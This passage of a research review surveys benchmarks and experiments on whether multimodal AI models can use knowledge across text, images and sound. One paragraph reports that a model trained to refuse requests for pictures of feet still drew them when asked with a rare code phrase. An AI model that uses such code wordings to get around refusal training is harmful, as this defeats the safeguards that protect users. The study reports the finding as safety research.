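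The difference on lettering may be smaller than it looks. Only 14 questions covered it, and a model guessing between two options would be right half the time on average. A model that could read the answer in 65 percent of cases and guessed the rest would score about 82 percent, whereas an image generator is much less likely to spell a word correctly by luck.

Most of the reading models also had no connection to the generators. The closest match was Gemini 2.5 Pro for reading and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for drawing. Pro scored 79 percent on counting and 93 percent on lettering, while Flash Image scored 75 and 79 percent. The study is evidence that counting is hard for current systems in general, but it doesn't measure how often one model contradicts itself, because it compares separate models and only by their averages.

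### Answering by drawing on the picture

Some answers are easier to show than to write. A person asked where the bus is in a photograph would point to it but struggle to give its coordinates. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Show, Don't Tell* to test spatial skills with SpatialGen-Bench, a set of 470 questions about pictures across 14 tasks, including counting, judging distance, finding objects and planning a path for a robot arm.

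Models that answer in text reply in the usual way, with a number, a letter or a set of coordinates. Image models draw their answer according to fixed rules, and in most tasks a program turns the drawing back into an ordinary answer:

- To count dice, the model puts a green mark on each one, and the program counts the marks.
- To compare the distance of two points, the model turns the scene into a map in which closer things are brighter. The program checks which point is brighter.
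- To locate an object, the model places a cyan dot on it, and the program reads off the position.

Both kinds of answer then go through the same scoring. The best text system, GPT-5.4, scored 61.0 percent, and the best image system, GPT Image 2, scored 54.5 percent. People scored 87.8 percent. The researchers told the text models to answer without reasoning in writing first, so GPT-5.4 could probably have scored higher.

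Wang, Yao and colleagues published question-by-question counts for these two models and for SenseNova-Vision-7B-MoT, an open model that they tested both ways. The last row of this table was added for this report and shows how many questions would be right in both words and pictures if success in one were unrelated to success in the other.

| | GPT-5.4 in text, GPT Image 2 in pictures | SenseNova in text and in pictures |
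|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 182 | 73 |
| Right only in text | 96 | 142 |
| Right only in the picture | 71 | 78 |
| Wrong in both | 121 | 177 |
| *Expected in both if unrelated* | *150* | *69* |

GPT Image 2 solved 71 of the 192 questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong, or 37 percent. This is limited evidence of hidden ability, because GPT Image 2 solved 54 percent of all the questions and so did worse than usual on the ones GPT-5.4 missed. Some of the 71 were also luck, since at least four of the tasks, with 135 questions between them, have only two possible answers, and random guessing would correct about half of GPT-5.4's mistakes on those.

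The two OpenAI models are different models, yet they were right on the same questions more often than would be expected if their results were unrelated. SenseNova is a single model, but its text and picture results were almost unrelated. Its picture was right for 34 percent of the questions it got right in text and for 31 percent of those it got wrong. This is partly because about a fifth of its pictures broke the rules or couldn't be read by the program, which weakens any relationship. Together with GapEval's results, this is a reason not to read too much into such figures. Two models can agree because they find the same questions hard, and one model can look inconsistent because its drawings are unreliable.

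When asked which point was closer, SenseNova gave the right answer in its brightness maps 83 percent of the time, but in text it was right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. There were only 30 of these questions, but a gap of 50 points is too large to dismiss as luck. SenseNova could extract the information from the photograph and put it into a picture, but it usually chose the wrong letter when answering in text.

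Text models, however, did better on average than image models at counting, comparing sizes, judging whether something would fit and predicting what would happen next. Wang, Yao and colleagues think that drawing helps when the answer is already visible in the scene, and text helps when the model has to combine several facts to find it. The results fit this explanation, but the text and image models also differ in size and training, and the researchers do not claim that modality itself caused the differences.

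The researchers also checked why the drawn answers failed. In 211 of its 217 mistakes, GPT Image 2 followed the rules and produced a readable but wrong answer, so messy drawings were not the main problem. But a dot in the wrong place can mean that the model picked the wrong object or that it picked the right one and misplaced the dot. Text answers have the same ambiguity. When asked to locate a bus, GPT-5.4 gave coordinates just outside it, so it may well have found the bus but written slightly wrong coordinates.

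### Newer models and the search for causes

The comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT Image 2, from July 2026, is much more current than GapEval's results. Several later tests cover newer image models but don't ask for the same answers in text. On the editing test in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), GPT-Image-1 scored 53.4 and one version of GPT-Image-2.5 scored 68.1, so OpenAI's current models would probably get higher picture scores on GapEval than GPT-Image-1 did. The mismatch may not have shrunk, though, because the text models have improved too.

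*Unison* (2026) pairs the questions differently. The tested model draws a picture from a description, and a separate judge model answers a question about the drawing. The tested model then answers the same question about a given picture. *What Generation Knows* (2026) compares a model's drawing and reading sides without asking for answers. It measures how strongly each side reacts internally to small changes in a picture, though a strong reaction does not mean the model would answer correctly. Only the drawing side reacted strongly in 28 percent of cases, and only the reading side did in 2.5 percent.

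Paired tests can show how often a model's answers differ between text and pictures, but not why. BAGEL answered 36 percent of world knowledge questions correctly in text but not in pictures. Those failures could include animals it can't draw, animals it can draw but didn't identify as the answer when drawing, and good pictures that the grader rejected.

Combining GapEval's method with GIR-Bench's would narrow this down. For each question, researchers would request the answer in text, a picture from a prompt that implies the answer, and a picture from a prompt that names it. If the model fails only when the prompt implies the answer, it knows the answer and can draw it, but doesn't get it into the picture. If it also fails when the prompt names the answer, it probably can't draw the thing. Researchers would need to repeat each request several times to rule out luck.

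Two recent studies each changed one step and left the rest alone. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), GPT-Image-2.5 went from 14.9 to 33.0 on the strict score when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, so it was able to draw the right picture in many of the cases it had failed. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) looks at the opposite direction, where a model draws a sketch to help it answer a question in text. The researchers replaced the models' own sketches with correct ones, and the models still struggled to use them. In those cases the main problem was often reading the picture, though someone who tested only the final answers might have blamed the drawing.

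## Tests that give the same question as text, image or sound

The paired tests in the previous section compared written answers with drawn ones. Other tests check for input inconsistency by presenting the same question as text, image or sound.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the form of a question changes a model's answer. Its benchmark, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), gives a model each question as typed text, as an image of that text, and in a mixed format. In the mixed format, a multiple-choice question appears as an image with typed options. For a maths problem, the image contains the facts and the final question is typed.

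The questions come from a new benchmark and three existing ones: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM-Symbolic (maths word problems).

A model that misreads an image answers a different question from the one it was given. To limit this problem, the researchers left out long questions and complicated formulas. In a separate request, they also asked each model to transcribe every image. Their main results cover only the questions that the model transcribed perfectly. Thirteen of the 15 models transcribed more than 90 percent of the images perfectly, and including the remaining questions barely changed the scores. The check can't rule out every reading error, because a model that transcribes an image correctly may still misread it while solving the problem.

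Models may also have seen the older benchmarks' questions and answers in training, since typed copies have been online for years, and this would help them most in the text format. The researchers therefore generated 150 new puzzles, called SoEBench, in which letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. A clue might be "2A + B = 15", and the model has to work out the value of an expression such as "3B − A + 2C". No model could have memorized these puzzles, and their digits and capital letters are easy to read.

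The researchers told all models to reason step by step, but they switched off the commercial models' built-in reasoning modes or set them to the minimum. The commercial models might therefore do better in normal use.

### Three measures of consistency

The first measure is the Render-Equivalence Rate (RER), the share of questions that get the same answer in all three formats:

RER = questions with three identical answers / all questions

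Identical wrong answers count too. The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) looks only at questions that the model can solve in some format, and measures how many of them it fails in another:

CFR = questions right in one or two formats / questions right in at least one format

Max Modal Coverage (MMC) is the share of questions the model solves at least once:

MMC = questions right in at least one format / all questions

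Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in all three formats. It gets 70 right in all three, 20 right in only one or two, and 10 wrong in all three. For 4 of those 10, it gives the same wrong answer each time. Its RER is 74 percent, because its answers match across all three formats on 74 questions. Its MMC is 90 percent, because it gets 90 questions right in at least one format. Its CFR is 22 percent, because it gets 20 of those 90 wrong in at least one other format.

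The models varied enormously. These are averages over the four tasks, in percent:

| Model | Identical answers (RER) | Failure rate (CFR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 |

Even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, failed 8.7 percent of the questions it could solve in another format. Larger versions of a model were not much more consistent. The 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, an open model, had an RER of 80.8 percent, compared with 78.4 percent for the 14-billion version. The 72-billion version of Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower than the 32-billion one.

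Some of these failures probably have little to do with modality. A model that reasons through several steps may go wrong after any small change to the prompt, such as different wording. REST doesn't include a reworded text version of each question, so it can't show how many answers would have changed if only the wording had changed.

### How much of this is guessing?

A model that guesses at random among four options will sometimes look consistent by luck. After its first answer, the second and third each have a one in four chance of matching it, so the expected RER is

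1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25%

It gets a question right at least once unless it misses three times:

MMC = 1 − (3/4)³ = 57.8%

It is right in all three formats only (1/4)³ = 1.6 percent of the time, so the expected failure rate is

CFR = 1 − 1.6/57.8 = 97.3%

DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny is very close to both figures, with 6.6 percent identical answers and a failure rate of 98.0 percent. But the match in RER is partly a coincidence. Only MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice, and the other two tasks require a number, which a guess will rarely get right. The 6.6 percent is the average of 2.3 percent on MMLU, 4.0 on ARC, 20.3 on GSM-Symbolic and 0 on the new puzzles. On GSM-Symbolic, the model solved less than 1 percent of the problems in the image format, so nearly all of its identical answers there must have been wrong.

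On MMLU, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny got between 25 and 30 percent right in each format and had a failure rate of 97.8 percent, so it was mostly guessing. Its answers were identical across formats only 2.3 percent of the time, which is less than random guessing would give, possibly because it favoured a different letter in each format. A model that always answered A to typed questions and B to images would never give the same answer to both. It would also be right in at least one format more often than a random guesser, as DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny was, with 68.7 percent. Its low consistency is therefore little evidence of whether it has knowledge that it can use in only one format.

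Guessing can't explain Phi-4's results on GSM-Symbolic in the same way, because the model had to produce the number itself. It solved 85.9 percent of the problems in at least one format but only 36.7 percent in all three, so it solved about half of the problems in some formats but not others. Whether the best result across formats is a fair estimate of a model's ability is a question for capability elicitation, but on multiple-choice tasks any such estimate has to allow for the 57.8 percent that guessing alone would give.

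### The advantage of text

Most models did best with typed questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solved 79.4 percent of the GSM-Symbolic problems as text, 60.1 percent in the mixed format and 50.5 percent as images. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 percent on MMLU in text and 77.0 percent in images. InternVL3-14B was one exception, doing slightly better with images on all three older benchmarks.

Van Sprang and colleagues conclude from the new puzzles that models are inherently better at text, even without memorized questions. Averaging their published accuracies over the 15 models gives a more mixed picture:

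| Task | Text | Image | Models better in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.2% | 65.1% | 12 of 15 |
| ARC | 81.2% | 75.8% | 11 of 15 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 78.3% | 70.8% | 12 of 15 |
| SoEBench | 51.3% | 50.3% | 9 of 15 |

On the new puzzles, models score an average of 1 point higher with text than with images, compared with 5 to 8 points higher on the older benchmarks. Six models did better with images, including InternVL3-2B, which solved 33.3 percent of the puzzles as images and 14.0 percent as text. Memorization may therefore account for part of the text advantage on the older benchmarks. But the new puzzles are also shorter and contain few words, so this comparison doesn't establish that memorization is a cause.

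The inconsistency did not shrink on the new puzzles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores were almost equal across formats, at 48.0 percent for text, 46.0 percent for the mixed format and 48.7 percent for images. But it often solved different puzzles in different formats. It solved 71.3 percent of them in at least one format and only 24.7 percent in all three.

The same thing happened with GPT-5-mini on a smaller scale. It solved 95.1 percent of the GSM-Symbolic problems in text and 97.4 percent in at least one format, so it got about 2 percent right only when some or all of the problem was in an image. A general weakness at reading images would lower a model's score in the image format, but it wouldn't explain why the model solved these problems only with an image.

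### Changing how the text looks

In a harder version called REST+, each of 1,085 MMLU questions appears once as text and in ten images. Nine of the images combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth has coloured letters. InternVL3-14B had the highest RER, at 72.1 percent, and GPT-5-mini dropped to 67.6 percent. Lower scores are expected because up to 11 answers have to match instead of three.

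The font made little difference, but resolution mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 often couldn't read the blurriest images, and transcribed only 57 percent of them perfectly, compared with 94 percent of the sharpest. On the images it transcribed correctly, its consistency was about the same at every resolution. But GPT-5-mini's RER was 75.1 percent at the lowest resolution and 84.0 percent at the highest, even on correctly transcribed images. So blurry text can affect how well a model solves a problem even when the model can copy the text correctly.

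Van Sprang and colleagues also report that coloured text works better than black text for most models. Every model scored higher with at least one of the six colours than with black at the same resolution. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, scored 81.9 percent with black text and 86.8 percent with red.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because each question appeared in only one colour, which leaves about 180 questions per colour. With so few questions, luck can easily move a score by 3 points, and picking the best of six colours makes a lucky improvement likely. Thirteen of the 15 models did better with red than with black, but they all saw the same questions in red, and those may have been easier. A fair test would show every question in every colour.

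The researchers had models transcribe the question from the image before answering it, and the results were inconsistent. This step seems like it should help a model that can read the image and is better at text. It improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy on all four tasks, but only by about 1 point. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on the new puzzles but lost 3.5 on MMLU, and InternVL3-2B fell from 33.3 to 9.3 percent on the puzzles.

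Transcribing the question helps if the model would otherwise have misread it, but these results cover questions that the models could already read. The task also still differs from the text version, because the image remains in the prompt and the model has to transcribe and solve the question in one answer. If the answer's length is limited, copying the question may leave less room for solving it.

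All of these images contain text. To test other kinds of picture, van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether the white bishop can capture a black pawn in one move. GPT-5-mini was right 96.4 percent of the time when the position was in text, 94.0 percent with a computer-drawn diagram and 61.5 percent with a photograph of a real board. The researchers also asked about the state of the board to check that models understood it, and still found that answers depended on the format. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three formats for 77.5 percent of the questions, the highest share among the six models tested. Random guessing would give three matching answers 25 percent of the time.

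### Sound in place of text or pictures

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of comparison to sound. It has 10,220 multiple-choice items, each in six versions. The question contains something in one modality, and the four options are in another. For instance, a model may be given a recording of a dog barking and choose between four pictures, or be given a picture of the dog and choose between four recordings. Other items involve the direction of a moving vehicle, the number of times a tennis player hits the ball, or the identity of a singer, given as a name, a portrait or a song.

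The table shows the percentage of questions that the best model in the test, a leading open model, and people answered correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent. "Picture" includes silent video.

| Question → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture → text | 88.6 | 76.3 | 95.6 |
| Text → picture | 79.8 | 59.6 | 91.8 |
| Sound → text | 71.0 | 62.0 | 92.4 |
| Text → sound | 64.4 | 55.4 | 91.1 |
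| Picture → sound | 60.8 | 50.5 | 86.4 |
| Sound → picture | 58.9 | 48.0 | 91.5 |

Both models did worst when they had to match sounds with pictures without any text. Wang, Liu and colleagues isolate the effect of sound by comparing versions that differ only in whether one side, the question or the options, is text or sound. When the question is a picture, replacing text options with recordings lowers Gemini's score by 28 points. When the options are pictures, replacing a text question with a recording lowers it by 21 points. The researchers add the two drops and report a disparity of −49, but the average of about 24 points is easier to interpret. The same two changes lower people's scores by 9 points and less than 1 point, respectively.

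Scores also depend on which modality is used for the question and which for the answer choices. Gemini scored 9 points higher when given a picture and asked to choose between texts than when given a text and asked to choose between pictures, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 17 points higher. This may be because comparing four pictures or recordings is harder than comparing four short texts.

The versions of a question in XModBench are less equivalent than those in REST. An image of a typed question contains the same words as the question, but a recording of a bark doesn't contain the words "dog barking". The model has to recognize the sound first, so it may answer wrongly because it can't identify the sound, not because it fails to use something it knows.

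In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the sound of a didgeridoo to the right word but failed to match it to the right picture. It apparently recognized the instrument by ear but may not have known what a didgeridoo looks like. Asking it to name the instrument in the picture would help test this. XModBench has the data for such checks, since every item comes in all six versions, but its main results are averages. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) compares the answers item by item, as a starting point for an intervention study inside three open models.

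Giving a model both the sound and the picture doesn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 88.6 percent with the picture alone to 89.8 percent with both. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 85.2 to 79.8 percent, even though the sound was correct and relevant.

### Speaking to a model and writing to it

Spoken questions allow a closer comparison, because a recording can contain exactly the same words as a text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four open speech models on the same questions as text and as speech, using the benchmark MMLU and reasoning questions from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. All four models did worse with speech on both. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 73.5 percent with text to 70.2 percent with speech on MMLU, and from 72.7 to 59.9 percent on the BIG-Bench Hard questions.

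Most of the second drop comes from one kind of task. In a separate run with different settings, Qwen2.5-Omni had these scores on the four kinds of reasoning question:

| Task | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Putting adjectives in the right order | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Following directions | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 64.8% | 56.8% |
| Working out who is telling the truth | 89.6% | 52.0% |

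The truth-telling task presents a chain of statements in which people comment on each other's honesty, and the model has to keep track of every link to answer. It did well when the questions were written, but when they were spoken it scored about as well as guessing between two answers. This task accounts for around three quarters of the total gap, so the 13-point average is a poor guide to how much worse the model would do on other spoken questions.

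As with REST, the failures went in both directions. Out of 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni got 233 right only as text and 107 right only as speech. Some of the 107 must be lucky guesses, because each question had only two possible answers. In all, the model got 340 questions right in just one form, although its total scores for text and speech differ by only 126.

Bad recordings are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The speech recognition program Whisper got fewer than 5 percent of the words wrong in a sample tested by Hsu and colleagues. They also tested a system that transcribes the speech and gives only the transcript to the language model. Accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 59.9 to 67.4 percent, but on the spoken MMLU questions it fell from 70.2 to 59.2 percent. Transcribing can introduce errors and changes the layout of the question and its options, and the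 comparison can't separate these effects.

Length may be part of the explanation, because speech takes up many more positions in the model's input than the same words in writing, and each position carries less meaning. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) lists this among the causes researchers have proposed. Hsu and colleagues found some support for it, since compressing the speech corrected some of the errors that occurred only with spoken questions. But length alone doesn't make a model inconsistent. InternVL3-14B, the most consistent model on REST+, used about 1,600 positions for an image of a question that took fewer than 170 as text.

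Many attempts to close the gap involve more training. A common method is to train the model to give similar probabilities to possible answers whether it hears a question or reads it. Other methods try to stop the model from losing its text skills while it learns to process speech, for example by mixing in material from its earlier training.

Hsu and colleagues also used questions whose answers could depend on stress, tone or background noise. On these, Qwen2.5-Omni did 34 points better with the recording than with text alone, though part of the difference came from how it formatted its answers. The gap is not cross-modal inconsistency, because the text version left out part of the evidence.

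### Naming something or showing it

A question can also refer to the same thing by name or with a picture. Someone might ask when a company was founded and either type its name or upload its logo. To answer the logo version, the model must recognize the company and know when it was founded, so a wrong answer could come from either step.

*SimpleVQA* (2025) describes a way to tell whether a model misunderstood an image or lacked the knowledge to answer a question about it. When a model gets a picture question wrong, the researchers ask a simpler question about what the picture shows. If the model fails this too, they attribute the mistake to poor understanding of the image. They also repeat the original question with the answer to the simpler one as a hint. If the model then succeeds, it probably knew the fact and lacked only the name of what was pictured. *SimpleVQA* reports that models were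 slightly better at storing knowledge than at understanding images, with much room for improvement in both. *ChineseSimpleVQA* (2025) similarly separates recognizing an object from knowing facts about it, and also finds performance gaps.

This method starts from wrong answers, so it can miss cases where a model didn't recognize the picture but guessed the fact correctly. The hint also gives the model a second try, so some of the improvement could be luck.

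*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests only the recognition step. The benchmark, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3,500 questions in which models must name a pictured animal, building, product, film or other thing. The researchers removed images with text that could give the answer away. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 47.4 percent right, followed by Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 with 46.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.8 percent and GPT-5.2 28.0 percent. These totals leave out pictures of people, because commercial models often refuse to identify them for privacy reasons, and a refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't recognize the person.

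Zhou and colleagues first tried the questions on five leading models and dropped every question that all five got right. They then removed some of the other easy ones at random. In the final set, 28 percent of the questions were ones that all five models had gotten wrong. The low scores therefore don't mean that these models fail to recognize half of what people show them.

Newer models score higher on a variant called WorldVQA ForceAnswer. Kimi's July 2026 announcement of its K3 model lists 56.7 percent for Claude Fable 5, 51.0 percent for Kimi K3 and 41.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the variant makes models answer every question, as its name suggests, these scores may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Forcing an answer should make little difference for models that rarely declined to answer, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which skipped 0.6 percent of the original questions.

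The models' stated confidence was also far higher than their accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each answer, Gemini 3 Pro gave at least 95 percent in more than 85 percent of cases. Of the models they compared, Kimi K2.5 had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, which still averaged 38 points.

WorldVQA has no matching text questions, so it can't show what the models know about the things they fail to recognize. A model that can't name a chestnut shortwing from a photograph might still describe the bird and its habitat when given the name, or it might know nothing about the bird. Zhou and colleagues found that harder questions tend to involve rarer things, which fits both possibilities because rare things appear less often in both text and pictures. They also write that models lag behind their text-only performance on nature and culture, but they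 don't publish text scores to support this.

A full test would include three questions about each item: what the picture shows, what the fact is when the question gives the name, and what the fact is when the question gives only the picture. Suppose a model identifies 80 of 100 logos and gives the correct founding dates for 90 of the companies when given their names. If the two results are unrelated, it should correctly date about 72 companies from their logos (0.8 × 0.9 × 100). If it dates only 50 correctly, failed recognition and missing facts can't explain all the errors. The clearest examples of a model failing to retrieve a fact from a picture would be companies where it names the logo and gives the right date for the typed name, but repeatedly gets the date wrong when shown the logo.

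## Experiments that teach a fact in one modality and test it in another

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many copies or written descriptions of the Harry Potter poster ChatGPT saw in training. ChatGPT's wrong description could come from a failure to use what it learned from the pictures, or from inaccurate descriptions on the web. The same uncertainty applies to the animals and landmarks in the paired tests.

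Researchers can avoid this by inventing facts. Suppose an invented person, Halsey Welson, appears in only one portrait, and a model learns the name only by training on that portrait. If the model later gives Halsey's eye colour correctly in text, it must have learned the colour from the portrait or guessed. Researchers test the model in the modality used for teaching, to check whether it learned the fact, and in the other modality, to check whether it can use the fact there.

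### Invented faces and invented words

Aerni and colleagues invented 600 people, with names such as Halsey Welson, and gave each a portrait. There is one person for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories (counting "none"). They trained two open models, Janus-Pro and the smaller Harmon, to generate the right portrait from the name alone. They updated only the backbone, and Janus-Pro was trained on each portrait about 100 times.

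Both models learned to draw portraits that mostly had the right attributes. For the text test, the researchers asked about one attribute at a time and listed every possible value, so the model only had to pick a letter. The text answers were right about a third as often as the portraits, and barely more often than the roughly 20 percent expected from guessing.

The training did not damage Janus-Pro's general ability to answer questions. On a short version of MMLU, it scored 44.9 percent before learning the faces and 46.7 percent afterwards. Harmon is weaker evidence because it handles text badly. When the researchers put a description of the face in the question itself, with the key words in German to prevent simple copying, Harmon still made many mistakes but did clearly better than guessing, so poor text skills can't explain the whole gap.

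The second experiment used 840 simple images, each with a shape in one corner of a patterned background. Every colour, pattern, position and shape had an invented ten-letter name, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle, and the models learned to draw an image from four of these names. The researchers held back a fifth of the combinations from training. The models drew these accurately too, so they had learned what each word meant for a picture, not just memorized whole images. But they did poorly when asked in text which real word matched an invented one.

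Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97 percent of its pictures, but in text it matched the position words to their meanings less often than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its best text result was on shapes, where it scored about 23 percent, compared with 14 percent expected from guessing.

These figures for single concepts rest on very few questions. The researchers asked each trained model about each invented word only once. With four position words and three training runs, that makes 12 answers about positions, compared with 21 about shapes. The score for shapes means about five right answers, where guessing would give three. The differences between concepts could easily be luck. The overall failure is less likely to be luck, because a model that could use its knowledge of the corners in text should have got nearly all 12 position questions right.

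In a third experiment, Aerni and colleagues looked at what this could mean for safety training. They taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase that is almost unknown online, and then trained it in text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89 percent of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24 percent of those that used the rare phrase. All the refusals of the rare phrase came from one of the three trained copies.

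This shows that a model trained to refuse one wording of a request can still produce the picture when given another. It is less clear that modal aphasia is the reason, because the refusal training never included the rare phrase, and a text-only model might also fail to connect a code word with a rule about its meaning. Asking the model to explain the phrase in words would have helped separate the two explanations.

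### Seven kinds of fact

In October 2026, Li, Hong and colleagues extended this approach in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* with a test called Knowledge Transfer Probing. They invented 50 facts of each of seven kinds, such as the number on a player's jersey or the shape of a badge. Each fact appeared in about 25 pictures of different scenes. The captions named the player or badge but never gave the number or shape.

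They trained BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and GLM-Omni. SenseNova-U1 works directly on pixels without a separately trained image encoder, and GLM-Omni is an in-house model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Unlike Aerni and colleagues, they updated the weights for both reading and drawing. They also trained the models on 10,000 unrelated text questions so that an unfamiliar answer format would not lower the scores.

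Each cell below gives the percentage of facts that the model got right in text and in pictures.

| Kind of fact | Guessing in text | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 16.7 | 14 / 20 | 16 / 70 | 20 / 32 |
| Size of a collection | 25 | 14 / 42 | 24 / 46 | 32 / 34 |
| Number on a jersey | 0 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 72 | 0 / 88 |
| Shape of a badge | 20 | 10 / 58 | 20 / 88 | 20 / 98 |
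| Larger country on a map | 50 | 24 / 60 | 40 / 24 | 68 / 98 |
| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 0 |
| Title of a book | 0 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 78 |
| **Average** | **15.96** | **8.86 / 31.43** | **14.57 / 54.00** | **20.00 / 61.14** |

The jersey numbers are the clearest case. SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of the 50 numbers correctly but gave none correctly in text. Answers had to match exactly in both modalities, and with 100 possible numbers, guessing would have little effect on the scores. The results for book titles look similar, but the two scores are less comparable because a drawn title could have up to three wrong letters and still count, while a typed one had to match except for capitals and punctuation.

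Li and colleagues conclude that some facts did pass directly from pictures to text, but the evidence is thin. Only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing on average, with 70 right answers out of 350, where guessing would give about 56. Most of the extra correct answers came from the maps. Luck doesn't usually produce a score this high, but this was the best result of three models, which makes a lucky score more likely.

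The question format probably explains BAGEL's scores below the guessing level. The questions did not list options, so a model could reach that level only if it picked from the right set of values. BAGEL got 24 percent on a question with two possible answers, so many of its answers probably named neither country.

### Two ways to help a drawn fact into text

Li and colleagues then tried to connect the two abilities. In the first method, they split each group of 50 in half. They added ten written questions with answers about each fact in one half and tested the models on the other half, which still appeared only in pictures. They thought a model might learn from some badges how to describe any badge's shape in words.

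The second method added interleaved training. For the same half, the model practised answers in which it starts to reason in text, draws the object, describes what the picture shows and then answers. The test still allowed only text. Finally, the researchers gave the models with interleaved training a different test, in which they could draw a picture before answering. The averages, in percent, were:

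| Training and test | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only, answer in text | 8.9 | 14.6 | 20.0 |
| Plus written questions, answer in text | 15.4 | 12.6 | 28.0 |
| Plus interleaved training, answer in text | 17.1 | 26.9 | 28.6 |
| Same training, draw before answering | 20.6 | 41.1 | 34.9 |

The written questions helped SenseNova-U1 most. Its score on badge shapes rose from 20 percent, the level of guessing, to 68 percent, and its score on maps reached 100 percent. A hidden pattern in the wording of the map questions could explain the perfect score, but this is less likely because the other two models stayed around 50 percent on the same questions. So SenseNova-U1 had learned something from the pictures that it could not use in text until it had practised with other badges and maps.

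BAGEL's improvement is less meaningful because the model only rose to about the guessing level, which could happen if the written questions taught it which answers were possible. The first row also seems to cover all 50 facts of each kind, while the others cover only the 25 in the test half, so small differences between it and the rest don't mean much.

Interleaved training produced a higher average than written questions alone for all three models, but the benefit is well established only for GLM-Omni. Out of 175 test questions, it added 25 right answers for GLM-Omni, three for BAGEL and one for SenseNova-U1. GLM-Omni improved mainly on badge shapes, which rose from 12 to 64 percent, and flag stripes, which rose from 0 to 40 percent. When GLM-Omni's training was repeated without the penalty for wrongly drawn pictures in the interleaved answers, its average dropped from 26.9 to 13.7 percent,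 so the gain depended on practice at drawing within the answer.

Neither method enabled the models to give any jersey number or book title correctly in text for the test half. The models could learn to give such facts in text, since after training on written questions they gave 72 percent of the numbers and 76 to 96 percent of the titles correctly for the half those questions covered.

Drawing first did help with the numbers. GLM-Omni went from 0 to 36 percent, SenseNova-U1 to 20 percent and BAGEL to 4 percent. In one example, SenseNova-U1 answered in text that the number on Dulmark's jersey was 69. When it drew the jersey first, the picture had the right number, 31, and the model read it off. This result supports Aerni and colleagues' suggestion that models might need to visualize things as part of their reasoning. It also means that the fact reached the text through a finished picture rather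 than a connection inside the network.

The researchers also checked whether the models answered correctly more often about facts that they drew correctly. After training with written questions, SenseNova-U1 gave the right text answer for 46 percent of the facts it drew correctly and 5 percent of the others. These figures combine all seven kinds of fact, and SenseNova-U1 did well at both drawing and describing badges and maps but failed at both for flags. Those differences between kinds would create such a gap even if the two abilities were unrelated within each kind.

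### From text to pictures

In the opposite test, researchers teach a model a fact in text and then ask it for a picture. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced UniSandbox, a set of such tests. They invented ten characters, each with an age group, gender, hair colour, skin colour, favourite fruit and favourite flower. One of them, Kaelorix, is a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers.

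For each character, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on 40 text questions and answers. They accepted a copy only if it answered every text question about the character correctly. Then they asked it for a portrait of the character or a picture of the favourite fruit or flower. A second task ran the other way: they taught a copy about two characters, described one of them by their attributes and asked for the portrait. The percentages of correct pictures were:

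| Model | From name to picture | From attributes to portrait |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP3o | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen-Image | 13 | 0 |
| BAGEL | 10 | 0 |
| Janus-Pro | 3 | 5 |
| BAGEL, reasoning in text first | 63 | 15 |

The models could state that Kaelorix's favourite fruit was the strawberry, which is easy to draw, but most of their pictures were wrong. BAGEL's score rose from 10 to 63 percent when it reasoned in text before drawing, because writing down the fruit's name turned the task into an ordinary request for a picture of strawberries. These are access failures, because BAGEL had the fact and could draw the object but did not use the fact when it drew without reasoning first.

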